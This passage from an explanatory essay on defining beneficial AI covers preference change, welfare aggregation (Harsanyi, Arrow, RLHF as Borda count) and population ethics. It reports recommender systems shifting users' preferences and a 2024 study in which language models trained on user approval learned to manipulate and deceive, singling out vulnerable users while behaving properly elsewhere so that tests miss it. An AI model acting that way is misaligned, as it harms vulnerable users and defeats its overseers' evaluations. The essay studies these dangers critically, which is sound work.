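If her earlier and later preferences count equally, conversion wins by 80 to 42, but if conversion has to be an improvement according to both sets of preferences, the robot must leave her taste alone.

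The proof that a robot's value cannot be negative doesn't settle which row of the table to use. It requires only a total for the two players to maximise, and any row can supply one. If the first row is the measure, a theorem of benefit would apply to the robot that converted her.

Treating her taste as one more feature of the world, like the number of clean cups, doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a reward based on the current state, including her current taste, is most naturally read as the first row again.

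### Earlier and later selves

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He called preferences like the fox's adaptive. People who form them stop wanting what they can't have, and they neither choose this nor notice it, unlike a Stoic, who deliberately learns to want less. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without. A robot that maximised satisfaction could help equally well by fetching a ladder or by telling the fox that the grapes are sour.

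Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the oppression of women. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are really free to do and be, because people may have learned to be satisfied with very little.

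The main objection is that calling someone's preference adaptive can be an excuse for ignoring it. A woman of fifty who gives up hope of becoming a concert pianist and joins a choir has adapted too, and her preference doesn't need correcting. Uma Narayan argued that women who go along with oppressive customs often see clearly what they lose and are choosing the best option open to them. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that an adaptive preference is worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection. This fits the woman who joins the choir, but it is less convincing for someone whose standards of reflection come from the same deprivation as the preference.

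L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices such as whether to have a first child. Paul argues that a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she is one, and that becoming one may change what she cares about most. Russell's two films would not solve this, because she would judge the life they showed her with the preferences of someone who has no children. Paul suggests that people in this position choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

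Critics reply that this is ordinary uncertainty, and that she can learn a lot from parents who resemble her. A machine with records of millions of lives might predict very accurately how satisfied she would be as a parent. That would deal with her ignorance, but the prediction would still judge her satisfaction by the standards she would have as a parent, and she has to decide whether those standards should count now.

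Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that the right choice for a person maximises a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves each assign to her whole life. Past selves get some weight, partly because the present self may be benefiting from sacrifices they made.

In the tea example, if the robot never converts her, all her selves prefer coffee and score the hundred days at 70. If it does convert her, her earlier selves score them at 60 and her later selves at 100. With a weight of w on the earlier selves, conversion is worth

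60w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 40w

which is more than 70 whenever w is below three quarters.

One difficulty is how to choose the weights, since the average itself can't determine them. Pettigrew's method also requires a common scale for the utilities of selves who may have little in common. A powerful machine adds a further problem because its choices affect which future selves will exist. It could raise the average by producing selves who are easy to please.

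### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, put the problem into a formal model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. In this model, an action can change the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and personal state θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, and any of these functions can score any action, including actions taken when the person was in a different state. Here θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from people's behaviour tend to mix them together.

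Their main example is a feed that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first, each showing is worth −100 to him and a day without one is worth +10. A single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom another showing is worth +100 and a day without one is worth −100. If the feed shows him conspiracy theories every day for ten days and each day is scored by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, compared with 100 if it never shows him any. By his original preferences, the same ten days are worth −1,000.

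No policy is best by both of Bob's reward functions, so a designer has to decide which function scores which day. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding:

| Notion of alignment | Preferences that count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays from the third day |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Converting Bob pays even if there is only one day |
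| Initial reward | Those at the start | The system can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, but the system may not alter their natural course | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still influence people |
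| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

Several of these resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that maximise long-term clicks are closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closest to final reward, because raters judge an answer only after it has had a chance to influence them.

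Initial reward can still give a machine reason to influence a person's later preferences, although it looks safer because the machine ignores those preferences. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. It may keep encouraging those ways of thinking when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Serving people's initial preferences can also cause them to lose those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine serving his initial preferences would persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though he was unhappy.

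Another approach is to limit how far ahead the machine looks. A robot that considered only today would make coffee, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences. They prove that, over a long enough period, real-time reward favours making the change if people's average reward afterwards would exceed the best they could get without it. Looking less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets clicks today but reduces trust later, so only a short-sighted system would use it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) notes that removing an incentive to change people's preferences doesn't create one to protect them, so a system may still change them by accident.

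The privileged set might be what a person would want if fully informed, which raises the problems of idealised preferences.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is the proposal that comes closest to guaranteeing benefit. A policy qualifies only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the qualifying policies, the designer picks one that no other improves on by some of those preferences without being worse by others. This would allow a machine to influence someone if she would be glad of it or indifferent, whichever preferences she came to have. For Bob, the only policy that qualifies is to leave him alone.

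That is the right answer for Bob, but Diana's case has the same numbers. She is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, a nudge is worth −100 to her. Once she has more energy, she values nudges at +100, even for days when she will be tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

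Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that the model must have left something out. They don't deny it, but doubt that designers could ever record everything relevant. The reply does show that we should look for some difference in how the two changes come about.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to put some of that information back. They would let a machine pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five limits on how it changes her:

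- It should not set her immediate wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on false beliefs separates the two hard cases. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. Asking people to look back on the change is a less useful test, because Kanwal and Tran have them judge by the preferences they end up with, and by then Bob is delighted. The conversion to tea involves no false belief, so whether it is acceptable depends on the size of the permitted change and on the baseline, and the framework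 leaves both open.

A baseline of no intervention suits a machine that might manipulate people, but for teaching software Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor. If someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, leaving those preferences undisturbed may preserve the harm. The framework has not yet produced a working system, and Kanwal and Tran describe its limits as one possible set.

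*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that alignment methods still tend to adopt a fixed target, and that personalised assistants do too when they aim at what a user currently seems to want. An assistant that agrees with its users may also make the problem harder for them to notice.

### Do feeds make people more predictable?

Russell's best-known example of machines changing preferences is social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms that maximise clicks "will, in pursuit of their long-term objective, learn to manipulate humans" so that people's clicks become more predictable. He adds that this may be contributing to polarisation and extremism. In *Human Compatible*, he suggests that this could happen because people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

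This hypothesis requires that predictable users produce more clicks, that the algorithm optimize over a long enough period to gain from making users predictable, and that it have enough influence over them to do so.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed that all of this can happen in a simulation. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that the recommender could satisfy more easily, and users with certain tastes made less random choices. The team scored each recommender both by users' preferences at the time and by their initial preferences.

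| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans for the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans for the long run, with a penalty for unwanted shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted recommender scored best on the preferences it had helped to create and worst on the original ones. With the penalty, it also served users' initial preferences and those they would have developed under random recommendations. So the incentive Russell describes exists, and designers can reduce it with some loss of engagement. But the researchers built the simulation so that a far-sighted system would act on the incentive, and they noted that nobody had measured how much this happens in practice.

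Experiments with real people have mostly measured political opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, some participants got recommendations in which three out of four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others got an even mix. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people a sequence of videos that either became more extreme or did not. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views about gun control and the minimum wage. CSSLab, which built the site, mentions one exception in *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a slight move to the right among conservatives. Sessions lasted about 23 minutes on average, so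 the results can't rule out slower effects, nor can they rule out effects on a few vulnerable people.

A longer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find a shift. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, attributes this to people continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm. Participants' party loyalties did not change.

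Results from other platforms are mixed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that people felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading posts that Twitter's engagement algorithm had selected. It also cites an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on such feelings over periods of up to three months.

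So a feed can change people's opinions, at least on some platforms and some issues. These experiments don't show that people became more predictable, or that any algorithm had learned to make them so. X's algorithm could have had the same effect by introducing people to accounts they liked. Russell's mechanism remains plausible for systems that plan far ahead, but the evidence for it in deployed feeds is weak, and there is even less evidence that it has caused political extremism.

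A field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to a feedback loop. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good, and engagement stayed higher after it ended because the recommender had learned from what users did during the campaign. Even here, users' preferences may not have changed, since the campaign may have revealed interests they already had.

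Two studies already described provide more direct evidence that people's wants changed. People who left Facebook for four weeks put a lower price on it afterwards, and some people who talked to a chatbot every weekday came to want it more while liking it less.

The clearest demonstration of a harmful incentive in chatbots comes from an experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn these users' approval, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a test on average users could easily miss the manipulation. The experiment doesn't show how many real people would be vulnerable, or whether the manipulation would change their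 lasting preferences as well as their ratings.

### Manipulation and education

Teachers change what their pupils want, and a music teacher who left every pupil's taste unchanged would have failed. A definition of benefit that forbids all influence on preferences would rule out tutors and therapists as well as feeds that promote conspiracy theories.

A person's approval afterwards doesn't show that they weren't manipulated, because successful manipulation produces approval too. A ban on deception works better and covers Bob's case, but it doesn't cover influence that uses no falsehoods, such as a feed that shows someone only true stories about crime, or the ten mornings of tea.

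A more demanding test is whether the person would still accept the influence after having it explained. Diana's trainer could tell her in advance that it will nudge her when she is tired because she is usually glad later, and she could agree or refuse. The breakfast robot would have to say that it plans to serve tea until she likes it, because tea drinkers are easier to please. She might accept that too, but she would have had a choice. The test isn't sufficient by itself, because people also need to be able to stop. Someone can know exactly how a feed holds their attention and still be unable to put it down.

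Such tests concern how a preference came about, so a theorem about how well the machine satisfies the preference afterwards can't replace them. Most definitions of benefit implicitly answer the question of which preference changes are legitimate. Real-time reward, for instance, treats them all as legitimate. ParetoUD comes closest to avoiding the question, by forbidding almost everything that any possible self would regret. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between this kind of caution and a judgment about which influence is acceptable. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

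Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences change too much to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They would instead align it with standards for what a good assistant does. The people affected would negotiate those standards, which could differ by role. A tutor might have permission to shape a pupil's tastes, while a robot that makes breakfast would have to ask first.

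## Benefit to many people at once

Members of a family may want different things from a robot that makes their breakfast. According to step D, benefits to individuals combine into benefit for all, which requires a rule for combining them. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. It turns many people's preferences or welfare into a single ranking of outcomes. Russell starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that under fairly modest assumptions the rule must be a weighted sum.

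### Why a weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, needed only these premises:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the consistency conditions of expected utility theory.
- So do the preferences of the group, or of a robot that decides for it.
- The group respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group, and if some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.

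It follows that the group's utility, W, has the form

W = a × U(Alice) + b × U(Bob) + …

where every weight is positive.

None of the premises mentions addition, so it helps to see where the plus signs come from. Write the utilities of two people as a pair, so that (10, 0) is an outcome worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and let the group's utility for (0, 0) be 0. Suppose the robot tosses a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Alice and Bob can each expect 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (5, 5), and the group must be indifferent too. But the group also values the toss at the average of its two possible results, so

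W(5, 5) = ½W(10, 0) + ½W(0, 10)

A toss between (10, 0) and (0, 0) shows in the same way that W(5, 0) is half of W(10, 0), and a similar one shows that W(0, 5) is half of W(0, 10). Therefore W(5, 5) = W(5, 0) + W(0, 5). The argument works for other numbers, so W is always a part proportional to Alice's utility plus a part proportional to Bob's.

d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that the usual statement of the theorem relies only on unanimous indifference. That is enough for a sum, but some of the weights could then be zero or negative. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Harsanyi's work a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory, and complains that ethicists have largely neglected it.

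The premise about the group is the easiest to doubt. Suppose a robot has one concert ticket, Alice and Bob each value it at 1, and their utilities have equal weight. The sum is the same whether the robot gives Alice the ticket or tosses a coin for it. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Defenders of the theorem can reply that if Bob minds having had no chance, his utility already includes this. But he might not mind, perhaps because he has learned never to expect a turn.

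Amartya Sen questioned whether the utilities being summed measure welfare. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Sharing gives a total of 40, and giving it all to one person gives 30, so with equal weights the robot shares it. The 20 means that Alice is indifferent between half a cake and a two-thirds chance of a whole one. Harsanyi's theorem applies whether she is indifferent because the second half would do her less good than the first or just because she dislikes gambling. The first would be a sound reason for sharing, but a dislike of gambling has little to do with how much good cake does her.

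The theorem also does not determine the weights. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot gives her the whole cake when r is above two thirds, gives it to Bob when r is below one third, and splits it when r is in between. All of these policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. The theorem rules out throwing the cake away, but someone still has to decide who gets it. Weymark (2012) also points out that the theorem concerns a single fixed set of preferences. If Bob's tastes change, the theorem allows his weight to change too.

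### Comparing one person with another

A utility function has no natural unit. Suppose a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob to maximize the unweighted sum of their utilities, and each of them assigns 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. The robot splits the cake, for a total of 40. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten leaves all his preferences unchanged, including those between gambles. But the sum is now 300 if Bob gets everything, 220 if they share and 30 if Alice gets everything, so the robot gives the whole cake to Bob. The robot can't find the correct scale by watching Bob for longer, because everything he does fits both scales equally well. The sum is meaningful only once somebody decides how a unit of Bob's utility compares with a unit of Alice's.

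Harsanyi's own method, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, is to have the judge imagine being in Alice's position with Alice's attitudes, then in Bob's position with Bob's, and consider which would be preferable. To judge what a steak dinner does for a vegetarian, the judge has to imagine eating it as a vegetarian. If the judge also supposes an equal chance of being any member of the group, the best choice is the one with the highest average utility, with everyone weighted equally.

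He admits that nobody can completely set aside their own attitudes, and compares the judge to a historian with strong political views who tries to be fair about the past. He thinks most judges would reach similar conclusions. In principle, he adds, we could infer people's levels of satisfaction from the laws of psychology instead, but we know too little about those laws. A machine with detailed records of millions of lives might have more of this knowledge, but it would still need an assumption about which facts, such as effort, facial expression or brain activity, show how much something matters to a person.

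A simpler method gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. This is easy to calculate and treats everyone alike, but it ignores differences in what people have at stake. If two colleagues are choosing a restaurant, and the worst outcome is a dull meal for one and a severe allergic reaction for the other, this method scores both outcomes as 0.

Money would provide a common unit for comparing people's preferences, but a rich person may offer £100 for something when a poor person who needs it more can offer only £10. For this reason, Fickinger and colleagues reject schemes in which people pay to express strong preferences.

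All these methods are rough, but a rough comparison is enough for many decisions. For example, the robot should share the cake as long as a unit of Bob's utility counts for between half and twice as much as a unit of Alice's. Sen proposed this kind of partial comparison, in which one option is better than another if it has the higher total for every reasonable set of weights. The more people differ in what they stand to gain or lose, the less often an option will pass this test.

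### Rankings without strengths

A machine could try to avoid comparing people by using only the order in which each person ranks the options. Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 why this is difficult. Suppose three people want to share a dinner:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Soup | Sandwiches | Salad |
| Bob | Sandwiches | Salad | Soup |
| Carol | Salad | Soup | Sandwiches |

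Two of the three prefer soup to sandwiches, two prefer sandwiches to salad, and two prefer salad to soup. Majority voting therefore goes round in a circle. Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majorities. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
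- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, observes that some of the constraints behind Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems. In particular, a machine that can compare how strongly people feel need not rely on rankings. Harsanyi's sum avoids the theorem this way, but it requires those comparisons.

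Companies that train chatbots on human ratings usually rely on rankings, asking raters which of two answers is better but not by how much. They fit a single reward function to everyone's choices. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters disagree for reasons the data doesn't record, this method amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer gets a point each time a rater ranks it above another answer.

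Suppose three raters rank the answers X, Y, Z in that order, and two rank them Y, Z, X. Then X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so the chatbot learns to give Y. If nobody had written Z, X would have beaten Y by three points to two. An answer that no rater ranks first can therefore determine which of the other two wins, which violates Arrow's condition about pairs.

The method also loses information about how strong each preference is. If nine students slightly prefer a short answer about university fees, and a tenth badly needs the longer one because it mentions a grant, the short answer wins nine to one. If the system could add up benefits, and the tenth student's benefit were ten times as large as each of the others', the longer answer would win.

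*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Luise Ge and colleagues, showed a more basic fault, which is that when the learned reward has a simple form, the usual method can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids this. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, including Russell, argued the same year that developers should deliberately choose their voting rule, who votes, and on what, since any method of training on many people's ratings uses some voting rule. Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed did not specify whose values they meant.

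### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about probabilities. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be sunny, and both want the same concert ticket. If their robot tosses a coin for it, each has an expected utility of 0.5. If the robot gives the ticket to Alice if it rains and to Bob if it doesn't, each has an expected utility of 0.9. Neither cares about the weather itself, but both prefer the second policy because each expects to get the ticket.

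A robot with fixed and equal weights is indifferent about who gets the ticket, so it could follow this policy only if it happened to break the tie according to the weather. Critch and Russell rule out such a lucky tie-break with an example about a cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing. No fixed weights can produce this result, because a robot with roughly equal weights shares the cake whatever its colour, and one with very unequal weights always gives it to the same person.

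Critch and Russell prove that a robot with a Pareto-optimal policy must instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that he or she gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, their weights become

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob

which is a ratio of nine to one. After a second day on which Alice is right in the same way, it is 81 to one. The robot also has to judge what is good for each person using that person's own beliefs. If everybody has the same beliefs, the weights never move, and Harsanyi's formula returns as a special case.

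Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, demonstrated this in a simulation of a robot whose two owners wanted it to reach different places. One owner believed that the robot's moves would always work, and the other believed that the ground was icy and one move in five would fail. The robot set off towards the second owner's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned round and went to the first owner's. When the ground was icy, the robot's first slip permanently reduced the first owner's weight to zero, because that owner had believed a slip was impossible.

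An obvious objection is that the result is unfair. Bob is just as hungry whether or not he is right about the colour of a cake. People are often wrong because they had less schooling or worse sources of information, and under this rule they would also lose their claim on the robot. Desai and colleagues call the result a little counterintuitive and recognise that someone who is losing may be tempted to stop cooperating.

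The bet also gives Alice and Bob a smaller total than sharing does, 30 instead of 40, whatever colour the cake turns out to be. A neighbour who thinks red and green equally likely would expect them to get 15 each from the bet, which is worse for both than sharing. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the cake, and at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. A robot could therefore be provably beneficial to each person, by that person's own beliefs, and still be certain to reduce their combined total.

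Critch and Russell mainly want to get people to share a machine at all. They hope that two countries might build one powerful system together instead of racing to build two. Countries will join only if the terms look good to them beforehand, so it makes sense to judge the policy by each side's own beliefs. Critch and Russell also assume that each partner knows what the other believes and still disagrees. So the theorem is a good guide to what informed partners would accept, but it gives no reason to treat a child or a stranger this way, since neither has agreed to a bet.

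### Malice and envy

In Russell's model of altruism, Alice's utility is w(Alice) + C × w(Bob), where w stands for a person's own well-being. If C is negative, her utility rises when Bob's well-being falls. Suppose Alice and two friends each have a C of −0.5 toward Bob, and their robot could lower his well-being from 10 to 2 without changing anyone else's. Each of the three would gain 0.5 × 8 = 4, for a total of 12, while Bob would lose 8, so a robot that maximizes the sum of utilities would hurt him.

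Harsanyi argued in 1977 that the sum should leave out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. On this view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but others have no obligation to help him satisfy his malice. A robot that followed this rule would count only Bob's loss of 8 and leave him alone. Russell asks in Science Focus whether machines should ignore such preferences, but he doesn't answer the question there.

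The economist Yew-Kwang Ng goes further and would ignore people's concern for others even when it is kind, because including it counts some people's well-being more than once. Suppose Bob now has ten friends who each care about him with a C of 0.5. His well-being then counts 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 times in the sum, while a lonely neighbour's counts once. A robot with one dose of painkiller would give it to Bob even if the neighbour were in five times as much pain. Harsanyi also excludes all "external preferences" from the social sum in his later work. This seems right for a robot that serves the public, and Bob's own well-being still counts in full.

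Excluding preferences conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. If two enemies each have a C of −2 and a well-being of 5, each has a utility of 5 − 10 = −5. If both rise to a well-being of 6, each utility falls to 6 − 12 = −6. So they unanimously prefer the outcome in which both are worse off, and a robot that ignores their hatred will overrule them. It probably should, but then the premise about unanimity is acceptable only for preferences that have already passed some moral test.

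Someone has to decide which preferences count as malicious, and some cases are less clear than sadism. A fraud victim who wants the fraudster to lose his money bears him ill will, with good reason. A worker who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same job may be envious, or may be right that it is unjust. Russell wanted to leave the content of preferences to the people who have them, but a machine that ignores malicious preferences can't fully do that.

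Envy is also harder to find than malice. Suppose Alice is fond of Bob, with a C of 0.5, but also dislikes falling behind him, and loses 0.2 for every unit by which his well-being exceeds hers (and gains 0.2 for every unit by which hers exceeds his). Her utility is then

w(Alice) + 0.5 × w(Bob) − 0.2 × [w(Bob) − w(Alice)] = 1.2 × w(Alice) + 0.3 × w(Bob)

She will make the same choices as someone who feels no envy and has a C of 0.25, so a robot that looks for negative numbers won't find one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists such relative preferences among the open problems, together with positional goods, which are valuable because other people have less of them. If two neighbours each want a bigger house than the other's, no robot can satisfy both.

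### The robot that goes to Somalia

A robot that adds up everyone's preferences can disappoint its owner even if nobody is malicious. In his Science Focus essay, Russell imagines Harriet coming home having missed lunch and asking her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Harriet may be proud of Robbie, but she will wonder why she paid for him.

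The alternative is a robot loyal only to Harriet. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that if she doesn't care about other people, it might steal for her. Making her legally liable would only teach the robot to avoid detection. Even within the law it would jump queues and exploit loopholes, which would become intolerable if millions of robots did the same. He therefore wants robots to give some weight to everyone and extra weight to their owners, perhaps depending on what they paid. Society might compensate Harriet when it needed her robot elsewhere.

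In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that any extra weight on Harriet could bring the stealing back. He is right. If dinner is worth 2 to Harriet, and the same hours of work are worth 100 to someone in Somalia, Robbie stays to cook only if her weight is more than 50 times a stranger's. But with a weight of 60, he should also take a bicycle that is worth 2 to her and 10 to its owner. No single weight makes Robbie both cook the dinner and leave the bicycle. He needs to treat harming a stranger differently from failing to help one, as rights usually do, and a weighted sum cannot make that distinction.

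Hanson himself isn't worried about loyal robots. He says that if nearly everyone has one, the robots will watch each other for cheating, and the problem will be no worse than with clever human servants. This is a reasonable answer to theft, but it is less convincing when applied to people who can't afford a robot or whose robot is less capable than Harriet's.

Someone who cares only about total welfare also has a reason to let Robbie cook. Nobody would buy a robot that always left, so no company would make one, and the people in Somalia would get no help either.

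### Monsters and people who pose as them

Robert Nozick's utility monster is a being that gets far more out of everything than anyone else does. Suppose a robot has 100 loaves to distribute among 100 hungry people, one of whom is a utility monster. Each loaf is worth 1,000 to the monster, however many it has already eaten, and 10 to anyone else. The total value is highest if the robot gives the monster all the loaves and the other 99 people starve.

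Some utilitarians accept this, and say it seems wrong only because nobody can imagine a life that good. Few people object when a hospital acts on a smaller difference of the same kind by giving its strongest painkillers to the patients in most pain. Other people change the rule. The egalitarian rule maximises the utility of whoever is worst off, which saves the 99, but it would also spend everything on a slight improvement for one person whom nobody can help much. Measuring everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 would remove the monster's advantage, but it would ignore real differences in need. Another option is to keep maximising the sum but limit what can be taken from any one person.

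Russell is more concerned about people who pretend to be monsters to get a larger share. Suppose three people share an office, and a robot sets the temperature to the average of what they ask for. They want 18, 20 and 22 degrees. If they are honest, the robot chooses 20. But if the third asks for 28, the average is 22, which is what she wanted.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voting rule will sometimes reward people for misstating their preferences if at least three options can win and no one person dictates the result. Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that involve chance. The only ones that never reward lying are lotteries over rules that each either allow only two possible outcomes or let a single person choose.

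Fickinger and colleagues applied the 1978 theorem to robots that learn by watching people. In their multi-principal assistance game, several people each show the robot what they want, and the robot maximises the total of the rewards it infers. A single person in an assistance game has every reason to teach the robot honestly, but when there are several, each has a reason to exaggerate. They show that a standard learning method is vulnerable to this exaggeration, and that a person can quickly compute which misleading demonstration would benefit them most.

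Economists know some ways around the theorem. If everyone has one ideal temperature and likes others less the further away they are, the robot can choose the median request instead of the average, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Auctions use payments to discourage exaggeration. Fickinger and colleagues say neither remedy suits robots that learn from demonstrations, because people's preferences are usually more complicated than a single ideal temperature, and there are no payments.

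Their own solution is for the robot to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. Someone who must live with the results of her own actions loses something by acting against her real preferences, and if the loss is large enough, acting honestly is her best choice whatever the others do. They call such arrangements collegial. In a vote among three people with three options, for a third of all possible preferences, a person's best vote depends on how the others vote. If the vote itself has consequences that matter to the voter as much as the robot's action does, the share falls to a ninth.

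They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter in 2016 and was making racist remarks within a day because users deliberately taught it to. They suggest that if it had learned from people's work accounts, those users would have had something to lose.

This solution becomes weaker as machines become more capable, because the more of the work a robot does, the less a person loses by giving a misleading demonstration. In one of their simulations, a person stopped lying only when her own results mattered to her about 100 times as much as the robot's did. In the paperclip game, by contrast, the woman makes two items and the robot makes 90.

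Honest demonstrations can also leave out important information. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would ever choose it, so a robot that only watched them would never learn that it is the best compromise. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot should work with people in turn and reward each of them only for choices they haven't made before, so that they also reveal their second and third choices.

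### People who do not exist yet

Harsanyi also assumes a fixed list of people for his sum, but some decisions affect who will exist. Eckersley mentions software that allocates doctors' time and so influences how long people live and whether they have children.

Decisions that affect who will be born are a problem for any definition of benefit that compares a person's life with and without the AI system. Suppose an AI system plans a country's energy supply. The plan changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century the population consists of different people from those who would otherwise have been born. Even if the plan also poisons the rivers, it makes none of these people worse off, provided their lives are worth living, because they would not have existed without it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

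One response is to compare total welfare instead of individuals. Suppose each life's welfare is a number, which is above zero if the life is worth living. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of 1 trillion, while two trillion people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion. Comparing totals therefore ranks the second population as better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and a powerful machine that maximised total welfare might create such a population.

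Maximising average welfare avoids that result but leads to a different problem. If 1,000 people each have a welfare level of 90, adding 1,000 people at 50, who would all be glad to be alive, lowers the average to 70. Adding 100 people at −50, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to about 77. By this measure, it is better to create the 100 people with bad lives than the 1,000 with good ones.

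Gustaf Arrhenius proved that such problems are not due to a poor choice of formula. Eckersley presents one of his theorems, which concerns four conditions that most people find hard to reject:

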